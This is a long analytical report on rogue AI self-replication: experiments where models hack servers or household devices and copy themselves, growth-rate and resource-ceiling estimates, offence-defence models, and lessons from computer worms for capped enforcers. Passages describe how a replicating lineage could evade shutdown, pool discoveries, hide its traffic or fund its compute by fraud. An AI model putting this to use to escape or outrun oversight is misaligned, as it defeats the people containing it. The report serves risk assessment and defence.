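These percentages leave out runs where the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times and Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate to about 73% for Opus 4.6, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. Leaving refusals out is reasonable for a measure of ability, since anyone who holds a model's weights can train them away. But a lineage would grow more slowly if its copies sometimes refused to continue.

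Air and colleagues also ran one chain outside the laboratory's simulated network, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction on the first machine, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to the second, and each new copy then copied itself to the next machine. The chain reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help, though the researchers had arranged for each machine to find the next one automatically.

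The task was easy in many ways. Each target had one simple flaw and no firewall or monitoring, and its login details were stored where real applications rarely keep them. The agent also knew which machine to attack, and that machine had a suitable chip and enough disk space. Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and they think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips. They didn't test whether an agent could do that.

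### Copies on household devices

Until recently, the need for a powerful chip looked like a serious constraint. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in the October newsletter *Import AI 432* that most computers lacked a chip able to run a language model, which restricted AI malware to expensive workstations and a new class of laptops.

A year later, two Anthropic researchers tried to get around the constraint. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could self-replicate on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, and concluded that this may be months away. They based this on several experiments, none of which showed the whole process on real devices.

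To test whether such hardware can run a capable model, one team connected 15 television boxes, bought for about $55 each, and split a 26-billion-parameter Google model among them because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic.

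Another experiment tested whether a model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of device. The Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (Centrum.cz) reports that the success rate for this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when earlier copies left notes for later ones. If notes also helped outside the laboratory, a lineage's growth rate would increase as it spread, even if its weights did not change.

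To test the full sequence, the researchers built a network of eight emulated devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It is far too large to run on a television box, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model on each device. The devices also had an open port that required no password. Freedom Bunker quotes Anthropic's description of the result as an "upper bound on real-world success".

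The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes critics' objections that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results therefore don't show self-replication. The critics are right about the eight-device test, because the small models that GLM-5.2 left behind hadn't shown that they could infect anything, and shutting down one server would have ended the spread. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Anthropic's researchers as conceding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

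The criticism has less force against their forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. A small model that did so could run on the devices it infected and would no longer need the separate server. But matching GLM-5.2 on a test with unprotected devices would not show how often the model could enter real ones, which depends on how many devices manufacturers ship with no protection.

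### From a success rate to a growth rate

The growth rate depends on the share of attempts that produce a copy and on how long each attempt takes. The tests measure the time an agent needs once it has a target, which Air and colleagues put at 30 to 60 minutes per copy. They have no figure for the time needed to find a target.

Suppose every copy makes one attempt per period, keeps running, and never runs out of targets. If 6% of attempts succeed, the population grows by 6% a period and doubles in about 12 periods. The table applies this calculation to three of the success rates above, using hypothetical period lengths.

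| Success rate | One attempt an hour | One attempt a day | One attempt a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | doubles in 12 hours | 12 days | 83 days |
| 33% | 2.4 hours | 2.4 days | 17 days |
| 81% | 1.2 hours | 1.2 days | 8 days |

Raising the success rate from 6% to 81%, the full improvement in Anthropic's models, makes growth about ten times as fast. Lengthening the search from an hour to a week makes growth 168 times slower. Over the plausible range, growth therefore depends more on search time, which nobody has measured, than on the success rate, which researchers have measured carefully.

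Success rates also vary with what counts as an attempt. Clark describes a study in which an agent found about 80% of the weaknesses in its surroundings, exploited about 53% of those, and replicated in 88% of the cases where it got in, for an overall rate of about 37%. The researchers had given it ready-made tools for replicating. Without them, the 88% figure, and so the overall rate, might have been considerably lower.

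On household devices, the time needed to make each copy would be the main limit on how fast rogue AI multiplies. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller model takes 28 to 51 hours to get running on a new device, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. If each copy of the smaller model made one attempt after another, the population would double every 2 to 4 days at a 45% success rate, or every 1.3 to 2.4 days at 84%. Finding and entering the devices would take additional time. These estimates fit the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman give, which some press reports shortened to a single day.

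### Chips and income

A lineage can only grow where it finds suitable hardware. The larger Qwen model needs about 119 gigabytes of disk space and two H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. The smaller ones each need one A100, an older Nvidia chip. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips, but they expect the fraction to rise as models shrink and companies install more such chips. By one estimate they cite, the best consumer graphics cards can already run models of this size.

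A replicator that can't steal a machine has to rent one. Renting an A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy that runs on one must earn $24 to $48 a day to stay running. If it earns more, the surplus can pay for another copy, which then has to earn its own rent. Growth could be quick while each new copy is profitable. But a thousand copies running the same fraud would compete for the same victims, and a lineage that depends on income reaches its resource ceiling at the point where an extra copy no longer covers its rent.

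In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues, it defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR used 10,000 H100 GPUs as a benchmark, and its authors disagreed about the threat. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues quote, that many H100s would cost about $220 million to $350 million a year. Rough estimates, based on weak methods, put worldwide fraud losses at tens of billions of dollars a year. If the total were $30 billion, a rogue population would need to take about 1% of it to pay for the fleet.

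Raising the money isn't obviously impossible, but spending it might be harder. The lineage would have to buy or rent scarce chips from companies that could demand proof of identity once they knew rogue agents were among their customers. The copies could buy through human accomplices or shell companies, but each purchase would leave records and involve people who could inform on them.

Some of METR's analysis is out of date. In 2024, no one had shown an AI agent breaking into a machine, copying a model onto it and having the copy do the same again. Models have now done this, including one that runs on a single rented chip. AI companies have also made replication a lower priority. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic, which once treated the ability to replicate as a reason for stricter safeguards, dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, and that OpenAI no longer holds up releases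 because of it.

Stolen hardware removes the need for income but may not supply much computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Using Kimwolf as a reference, Anthropic's researchers estimated that a fleet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or roughly one for every 14 devices. According to Centrum.cz, they estimated that the fleet's total computing power would equal that of 40 H100s at most.

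This is one of the few published estimates of a resource ceiling, and it shows that the number of copies can be misleading. Together, the 133,000 copies would have 1/250 of the computing power in METR's benchmark. Anyone could rent the same power for around $1 million a year. An enforcer that had to remove copies one at a time would face an enormous caseload, but the copies could do only modest damage by thinking. They might do more harm by using the devices' internet connections, as ordinary botnets do.

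The estimate also falls far short of the more dramatic warnings. A month before the experiments appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" within a year, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). To reach that scale, a population running only on television boxes would also have to break into data centres, which the article notes the experiments did not demonstrate.

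### Slow hardware, rivals and watchful owners

At 0.39 tokens a second, a model needs about three days to produce 100,000 tokens, and an agent could easily use that many on one complicated job. So an agent on this hardware would react slowly. If a manufacturer changed a password or closed a port, the agent might take most of a week to find another way in. Copies that cooperated, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, would lose less time.

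Rival lineages would limit each other's growth, but that would help enforcers only a little. Two lineages that compete for the same television boxes share one ceiling on their total number of copies, and enforcers have to remove the copies of both. Enforcers would benefit if each lineage tried to keep the other out by patching the flaws it had used, because fewer devices would be open to attack. But competition could also favour whichever lineage needs the least memory, which would run on fewer devices per copy and so have a higher ceiling. All of this is conjecture, because none of these tests put two lineages on one network.

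Cleanup by owners and their internet providers is a better-documented limit. When providers quarantined homes infected by Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customer. NDTV reports these figures, citing Anthropic's post. If infections disappeared at a steady daily rate, quarantine would shrink any lineage that takes more than about four days to double. Without notification, only lineages that take more than about a week to double would shrink.

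Those thresholds fall in the middle of the range for household replicators, so the outcome could go either way. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because a provider has to detect an infected home before quarantining it, and an AI agent could learn to keep its traffic inconspicuous. Still, households and providers remove a share of the replicators without using any of the enforcers' capped budget.

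### Different pictures of escape

Published accounts of an escape differ mostly in what they expect to limit growth. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Cybernews, describe three forms an escape could take. The first, a "digital slime mold", would spread across insecure devices, limited by their slow hardware. The second, a model skilled at hacking, could breach data centres "at a high pace", limited mainly by how many were vulnerable. The third, a model that scams people for credit with cloud companies, would grow as fast as its income. The researchers give a doubling time only for the first. They regard slow replicators as an early sign of faster ones that could enter better-protected machines.

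*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers agents that copy only small text files containing their instructions and memories, and rely on an outside model to think. These files take seconds to copy, whereas the model weights that Air and colleagues transferred filled 119 gigabytes. The agents' growth would then depend on finding places to run and paying for the model.

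This kind of lineage could probably grow faster than any in the tests, but it would be easier to stop. The company that provides the model could cut off every copy that used its service, if it could tell them apart from legitimate customers. The danger would increase if the agents could switch to open-weight models on computers that nobody supervises. The essay mentions Moltbunker, a project that advertises a decentralised network on which agents can replicate without gatekeepers. According to the essay, the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but it is plausible that a working equivalent will appear within a year.

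### Is the growth really without limit?

A lineage couldn't keep doubling every hour, because it would run out of suitable servers within a day or two. The rate that Air and colleagues observed could hold only while the lineage had vulnerable machines close at hand, for example inside one company's data centre. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which the lineage could find more vulnerable machines.

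A short burst of growth could still defeat a capped enforcer. If the enforcer removes 100 copies a day, the escape threshold falls from about 1,010 copies for weekly doubling to about 290 for doubling every two days, and to 6 for hourly doubling. Air and colleagues quote a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a lineage that doubles every three days grows about tenfold, while one that doubles hourly fills every machine it can reach.

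The growth rate is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 100, because it depends on whether the lineage runs on data-centre chips or household devices and on how long it takes to find new ones. The resource ceiling is no better known. The only estimate for household devices is based on one botnet and on current models. Nobody has made an estimate for servers with powerful chips, because there is no published count of those that are both reachable and vulnerable.

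A replicator would obey no cap that humans set, but the number of machines it could run on would still limit its growth. If that ceiling were 133,000 copies and the lineage doubled every three days, growth would peak at about 7,700 new copies a day, and enforcers who could remove more than that each day could contain it. But models that need less memory would raise the ceiling, and so would each year's sales of new chips and devices. Regularly counting the exposed machines that can run a capable model would show how fast the ceiling is rising, without anyone having to build a replicator.

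## Does attack or defence gain more as both scale up?

When both sides have more AI, a single well-protected target can hold out against a very large number of attackers. This is of limited help to an enforcer on a fixed budget, because a replicator can attack poorly protected machines instead. The result also assumes that defenders keep adding defences as attackers multiply.

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given increase in an attacker's spending. If the attacker spends an extra $1 million and the defender can cancel the effect with $100,000, the balance favours defence. The replication tests used targets with one flaw and no monitoring, so they don't show how the balance would change if defences improved along with attackers.

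### Many attacks on one target

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target with n defences, such as passwords, firewalls and antivirus software. An attack must get past all of them. If each defence fails with probability p, independently of the others, an attack succeeds with probability p^n. The probability L that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is then

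L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When a breach is unlikely, the number of attacks that the target can face at a given level of risk is roughly

N ≈ L/p^n

In his main example, L is 0.001 and p is 0.43, so each defence fails nearly half the time. Ten defences are enough against about five attacks, but they would let through more than 200 of a million. With 25 defences, the risk from a million attacks would fall back to about 1 in 1,000, and 41 would do the same against a trillion. Every extra defence multiplies the number of attacks the target can withstand by 1/p, or about 2.3. Stronger defences would also help, since ten could withstand a million attacks if each failed about 13% of the time.

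Assuming that attacks are independent is pessimistic for defenders. Ordinary computer worms repeat the same attack, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn is interested in AI attackers creative enough to try something different each time. Near-identical copies of one AI would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Defences that only slow attackers down

A defence can be useful even if every attacker eventually gets past it, as long as it gives defenders time to notice the attack. In the delay version of the model, an attacker needs time τ to overcome each defence, and defenders detect the attacker at rate λ during that time. The attacker gets past all n defences undetected with probability e^(−λτn), which replaces p^n in the equation for L.

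If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same, but attackers can fit more attacks into the same period. Lohn considers 1,000 attackers over a period 100,000 times as long as it takes to overcome one defence, with λτ equal to 1. About 25 defences would keep the risk of a breach at 1 in 1,000 by his formula, or about 39 if both sides became a million times faster.

Defenders fare much worse if only the attackers speed up. Halving λτ means the target needs about 50 defences instead of 25. If it has only 25, each attack becomes about 270,000 times more likely to succeed. An enforcer that has to wait for human approval before it acts could easily lose this much speed. But defenders can slow attackers down, for example by limiting file transfers or locking an account after several wrong passwords. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

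### Attackers that learn

In the last version of the model, an attacker learns from failure. Once it has beaten a defence, that defence stays broken for that attacker. If each attempt on a defence succeeds with probability p, the attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before it has broken all n. Defenders detect it on each attempt with probability d. When they do, they remove it and repair everything it broke. With N_A separate attackers, the probability of at least one breach is

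L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1−p)/p))^(N_A)

When p and d are both small, the defences have a reasonable chance of holding only if

nd/p − ln(N_A) > 1

Defenders can raise the left-hand side by adding defences, detecting attackers more often or making each defence harder to beat. The number of attackers enters only through its logarithm, so modest improvements in defence can offset huge increases in attackers.

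With 100,000 attackers, ln(N_A) is about 11.5. If p and d are both 5%, 13 defences just satisfy the condition, but the risk of a breach is still about 27%. Lohn recommends satisfying the condition by a margin of more than a few. With 15 defences the risk falls below 5%, and doubling the detection rate to 10% would then reduce the risk to about one in 100 million.

This sensitivity also works against defenders. If the detection rate in the 15-defence example fell from 5% to 2.5%, about 70 of the 100,000 attackers would get through. A budget cut that halved an enforcer's monitoring could therefore turn a small risk of any attacker getting through into a near certainty.

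Lohn treats the number of attackers as fixed, while a lineage grows. If it starts with N₀ copies and grows at rate r, the condition at time t becomes

nd/p > 1 + ln(N₀) + rt

If p and d are equal and the lineage doubles every week, the target needs one more defence roughly every ten days. The work of adding defences therefore stays steady while the lineage grows exponentially, and it ends when the lineage reaches its resource ceiling. About 16 defences would be enough against the 133,000 copies that Anthropic's researchers estimated for a large fleet of household devices, with the same margin as in the 15-defence example. If each copy attacked a hundred times, the target would need about 20.

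This is encouraging for any target worth a lot of protection, such as a data centre or the servers the enforcers run on. The enforcers could probably survive attacks by a lineage far larger than any they could remove.

### Why a replicator can avoid the problem

A replicator doesn't have to get into any particular machine. Suppose a lineage makes a million attacks, and each defence again fails 43% of the time. If it aims them all at one target with 25 defences, the chance that any succeeds is less than 1 in 1,000. If it instead attacks a million machines once each, and each machine has two defences, about 185,000 attacks succeed.

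A third defence on each of those machines would reduce the successes to about 80,000. That would more than halve the lineage's growth rate and so more than double the escape threshold. The owners would pay for the defences instead of the enforcers, but somebody would have to install and maintain a million of them.

Defences can also fail together. If one attack in 100,000 can bypass every defence, for example by using a stolen administrator's password, adding more defences won't reduce the success rate below that. Enforcers that all run on the same AI model could have the same problem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate that when several AI monitors combine their judgements, independent errors increasingly cancel out as the number of monitors grows. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.2, no number of monitors can do better than five independent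 ones. A cap on the number of enforcers may therefore reduce detection only slightly, since the hundredth identical enforcer would notice almost nothing that the others had missed. The cap would still limit how many rogue copies the enforcers can remove.

Lohn's assumption that attackers keep their discoveries to themselves is the most doubtful one for replicators. Lohn reasons that attackers would be reluctant to share widely because defenders might be listening. This makes sense for rival criminals, but copies in one lineage have more reason to cooperate, as they do in Crawley and Tanaka's model. In the example with 15 defences, an attacker needs about 300 attempts, and one working alone would almost certainly be caught. If 300 copies made one attempt each and pooled the results, defenders would catch about 15 of them and might not learn what the others had broken.

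Sharing also has a downside for the lineage. If capturing one copy leads defenders to change a password or fix a flaw, every other copy that relied on it is locked out. The model omits this effect, so it understates the strength of defence in that respect.

### When both budgets grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance depends on how much both sides spend. In their models, growth in both budgets first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. Some older definitions instead treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attack just overcame $1 million of defence, $6 million would just overcome $2 million.

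One model describes a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the border, while the attacker concentrates its forces at a few places. To break through at a place, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there, and each place fits only one unit of force. The table applies the model's formula to the original example, in which equal forces meet at a border with 10 places, and to two variations.

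| Attacking force | Breaks through: equal defence, 10 places | Breaks through: equal defence, 20 places | Breaks through: defence fixed at 2, 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

With equal forces and 10 places to attack, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first because the defence is thin everywhere. Once each side has five units, the defender is strong enough at every place to stop the attacker. With 20 places, the defender needs ten units to reach that point. Growth in both budgets therefore favours the defender eventually, but the required spending rises with the number of places, and the internet has an enormous number of them. This is the main argument that larger budgets favour attackers when there are many places to attack.

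A capped enforcer is closest to the last column, where the defender never reaches the turning point because only the attacker's budget grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't predict that defence wins in that case. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations with weak security, similarly points out that the favourable result matters in practice only if companies invest in cyberdefence.

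The other model is about software flaws. Suppose a system has F flaws, and the attacker and defender each search at random, with enough effort to find A and D of them. The defender fixes whatever it finds. As long as neither number exceeds F, the attacker can expect to end up with

A(F − D)/F

usable flaws. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5 on average. If each finds nine, it has 0.9. A defender whose budget stays at five does worse as the attacker's budget grows, but it can't do worse than leaving the attacker with the five flaws it missed. So a fixed budget limits the damage in this model, which it doesn't do in the simple model of a growing population.

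That limit holds only if nobody adds new flaws during the period and owners install the fixes. On a television box that no one updates, a flaw stays open even after someone discovers it. Garfinkel and Dafoe do expect defence to win decisively if defenders can ever find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

They also find that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives an example in which a strong defensive AI closes a million weaknesses and a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. If the two search at random, the attacker succeeds if just one of its thousand is outside the defender's million. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Enforcers would probably run better models than replicators that depend on stolen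 or open-weight ones. How much this helps depends on how much their discoveries overlap, which researchers could measure without releasing a replicator.

### When attackers keep improving

Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, consider an attacker whose capability grows exponentially. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but it is one of the closest published parallels to the case of an enforcer on a fixed budget.

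They assume that detection must keep pace with the attacker's capability. If detection costs C per year at the start and capability grows at rate g, the cost also grows at rate g. Adding up all future costs, and discounting later ones at a rate ρ per year, gives a total of

C/(ρ − g)

This total tends to infinity as g approaches ρ. In the paper's example, C is 0.5 and ρ is 10% a year. The total is 5 if capability doesn't grow and 50 if it grows by 9% a year. A budget of 8 covers detection only if capability grows by no more than 3.75% a year. Permanently removing whatever the attacker could exploit, for instance by revoking a dangerous permission, costs 2 however fast the attacker improves.

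Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no finite budget is enough once growth exceeds 3.75%. Their formula doesn't support this, because it gives a total of 10 at 5% growth, which a budget of 10 would cover. Growth has to reach the discount rate before every finite budget fails. Even then, the total is infinite only because the formula assumes that exponential growth continues forever, and a population with limited resources can't grow that way.

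For an enforcer with a fixed daily cap, however, the computing power needed each day matters, not the total. If the amount needed to keep up grows at any steady rate, it will eventually exceed the cap, even when the discounted total is quite small. Discounting changes how much weight people give to future needs, but it doesn't let an enforcer borrow next year's computing power today.

Another part of the paper gives the defender a fixed capacity for preventive work. Let a be the attacker's capability and P the amount of prevention in place. They change according to

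da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa

Here μ is how fast capability (a) would grow without prevention (P), δ is how fast capability decays, and θ is how strongly prevention slows its growth. The defender adds prevention at a fixed rate π, while each unit of capability opens new weaknesses at rate ξ. Prevention therefore builds up only while a is below π/ξ, and capability shrinks only while P is above ln(μ/δ)/θ.

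With the values Nagaraj and Lee choose, those levels are 0.6 for capability and about 1.61 for prevention. An attacker that starts below 0.6 against prevention above 1.61 fades away, while one that starts above 0.6 against prevention below 1.61 grows out of control. In other cases, the outcome depends on how far each side is from its threshold. As with the escape threshold, a defender with a fixed capacity can win or lose depending on when it starts. But the model tracks an attacker's skill instead of its number of copies, so the thresholds can't be converted into a removal capacity.

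The paper generally advises spending on prevention, but its own mathematics weakens the case for this if more capable attackers keep opening up new weaknesses (ξ above zero). The cost of gradual prevention then also tends to infinity as growth approaches the discount rate. Prevention may still cost less than detection, but only by a limited factor.

### Who has the defender's advantages?

Formal models leave out much of what matters in real conflicts. In his broader study, Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature that cyberspace favours defence and nine that it favours attack, and considered how AI might change each.

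| Said to favour defence | Said to favour attack |
|---|---|
| Defenders shape the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| They can limit the damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can supply computing power on site | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get past every defence | Targets are easy to find |
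| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders' systems must stay reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders repeat the same weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Many systems depend on a few components |

Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence, and he calls his assessments preliminary. The list is even harder to apply to enforcers, because several of the defender's advantages belong to whoever controls the machine. A bank can observe and rearrange its own network. An enforcer pursuing a copy on a rented server abroad is in the intruder's position, because it can do neither without the owner's help and the replicator may have set up the server to suit itself.

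Defenders' advantage in local computing power may persist when the attacker is a self-replicating AI. Lohn notes that defenders can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws on their own computers. An attacker inside someone else's network can't scan it there or send it elsewhere without risking detection. A replicator on stolen hardware would run the same risk whenever it needed to do heavy computation. More attacks would also give defenders more chances to trace the attackers' tools and servers, and defenders could share what they found.

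Bureaucracy and the need for reliability would slow enforcers considerably. Defenders may need approval to stop a program or wipe a device, and when approval is the slowest step, Lohn expects faster technology to help attackers more than defenders. He also cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines in 2024. An enforcer that removed software from thousands of computers at once could cause a similar accident, so some of the delay is worth keeping.

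Improving enforcers could also help replicators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software flaws may also help attackers find and exploit them. If so, an enforcer's operators would have to keep its methods from replicators as well as protect its budget.

Very little measurement supports these arguments. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) proposes a classification of the factors that shift the balance and acknowledges that it still needs measurable indicators. The paper suggests simulations with artificial agents in controlled environments. One such simulation could give enforcers a fixed budget and let the replicators' resources grow, which would test a case that the published models mostly leave out.

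### Losing in one domain

Even if enforcers do well in cyberspace, humans could still lose in another domain. Barten and Martin, in an essay on defensive AI, argue that defence may fail in a single domain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example from biology, where even a very capable AI may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. Giving defenders better models or more computing power might not be enough to overcome this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it.

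This matters for capped enforcers because the escape threshold concerns only the number of copies. An enforcer that takes a month to clear a lineage has succeeded if the copies commit fraud in that time, but it might act too late if a few of them could help someone make a biological weapon. The damage would then depend more on how well laboratories and suppliers had guarded their materials than on how many copies the enforcer removed.

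## What do computer worms and the 2026 agent incidents show about containment?

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. Their outbreaks are the closest thing to a measured record of replicators facing defenders with limited means. In each of the three outbreaks described here, a patch existed before the worm did, and the worm still infected tens of thousands to millions of computers. The agents in the 2026 AI incidents didn't build up a population on other people's machines, but the incidents show how long a well-equipped company can take to notice what its own agents are doing.

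### Three worms that outran a patch

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had patched on 26 June 2001. A slow version appeared on 12 July and a fast one on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, tracked the fast version by recording the random probes that reached their research networks. The fast version infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute.

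These figures fit the equation with a resource ceiling fairly well. With a ceiling of 360,000 computers and a doubling time of about 37 minutes, the formula rK/4 gives a peak of about 1,700 new infections a minute. Defenders would have had to clean nearly 3 million computers a day to overcome the peak growth that Moore and colleagues measured.

The outbreak stopped because the worm's own code made it stop spreading at midnight and start again on 1 August, not because defenders ended it. In the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned and infected about 275,000 addresses in a day. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but some computers caught it again while their owners were installing the patch.

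Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, spread much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. Many network operators began filtering its traffic within an hour, and conditions for filtering were ideal because the worm used a port that few important services needed. The filters relieved network congestion but did not limit the spread, because it was already over.

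Conficker, the third worm, attacked a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008. It appeared on 21 November, and a year later its first two versions were on five to thirteen million computers, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

| Worm | Patch came first by | Doubling time | Reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
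| Code Red (2001) | 23 days | about 37 minutes | 359,000 computers in under 14 hours | most machines still unpatched after 12 days |
| Slammer (2003) | about 6 months | 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 computers, most within 10 minutes | filters within an hour |
| Conficker (2008) | 29 days | varied by country and version | 5 to 13 million computers after a year | coordinated blocking after about two months |

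An enforcer that removed 100 copies a day would have had an escape threshold of about four copies against Code Red, and it would have lost to a single copy of Slammer.

Counting the copies was also hard. Between 2 and 16 August 2001, about two million addresses sent out Code Red, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many home and office computers changed address from day to day, so a running total of addresses counted them repeatedly. An enforcer that used such a total to judge whether a lineage had passed its escape threshold could overcount the copies by a factor of more than ten.

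This record probably makes defenders look worse than they are, because researchers study the worms that succeed. Moore and colleagues list several other worms between 1988 and 2001 whose spread was limited.

### How quickly and how widely filters must act

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated what it would have taken to contain Code Red. In their model, growth slows as vulnerable computers run out, as in the equation with a resource ceiling. Each infected computer tries 10 random addresses a second. With about 4.3 billion addresses and 360,000 vulnerable computers, it finds a vulnerable computer about every 20 minutes at first.

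The study compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks traffic from computers that defenders have identified as infected. Content filtering blocks any traffic containing the worm's signature, wherever it comes from. Blacklisting kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers over 24 hours if defenders reacted within 20 minutes. Content filtering achieved the same result if they reacted within 2 hours.

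The 20-minute limit follows from how fast the worm spreads. If defenders block every infected computer before it has found one victim on average, each infection leads to less than one other and the outbreak dies out. Likewise, to contain a lineage with growth rate r per day, enforcers have to remove each copy within 1/r days of its start. That is about 10 days if the lineage doubles weekly, about 4 days if it doubles every three days, and under an hour and a half if it doubles hourly.

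These are best cases for an enforcer on a fixed budget, because the simulation assumes that defenders can blacklist any number of computers without falling behind. Content filtering depends less on this assumption, because one signature covers every identical copy of a worm.

Faster worms leave defenders much less time to react. If each infected computer tries 100 addresses a second, defenders have to start blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering has to start within about 2 minutes.

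These figures assume that every network takes part. With a reaction time of 2 hours and filters on three-quarters of customer networks, Code Red would still reach over 25% of vulnerable computers. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers would keep it under 5%, since most traffic passes through them. But against a worm that tries 100 addresses a second, even filters at the top 100 providers couldn't hold infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Those providers covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable computers, and the worm would keep spreading over the rest.

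This suggests that access to a few large networks may help enforcers more than a larger budget. It also suggests that a fast lineage could survive if just a few networks refuse to cooperate.

Moore and colleagues also describe limiting how often a computer may contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate traffic. The growth would still be exponential, but a tenfold fall in a lineage's growth rate would raise the escape threshold tenfold without using any of the enforcers' cap. The limit might barely slow an AI agent that chooses its targets carefully and so needs few new connections.

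### Cutting off control without cleaning up

Defenders contained the Conficker worm by keeping its author from using the internet domains it checked for instructions. Infected computers contacted 250 new domains a day, and whoever had registered one of them could try to send instructions. In late January 2009, companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered the domains first or blocked them.

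The author responded with a new version that, from April, generated 50,000 domains a day across more than 100 national and other registries. One programmer could presumably change the code with modest effort, but the group had less than three weeks to organise cooperation across more than 100 countries. Each infected computer tried 500 of the 50,000 domains each day. If the group had missed one domain in a thousand and the author had registered all of those, about 40% of the computers could have received new instructions that day.

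The group blocked most of them. Small errors in March had let the author update nearly a million computers, and the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, but The Rendon Group found that nearly everyone it interviewed considered the blocking a success. This somewhat supports the idea that enforcers can contain a lineage by disrupting communication instead of removing copies. ICANN (2010), which coordinates the domain name system, describes a containment effort of nearly a year, so disruption can take prolonged effort.

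Shortly before Conficker, the security company FireEye attempted the same task against Srizbi, a large network of infected computers that sent spam. FireEye registered domains before the criminals who controlled the network could. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer fund it and the criminals regained control. This is the closest case in this record to an enforcer with a fixed budget losing to an opponent that only had to wait.

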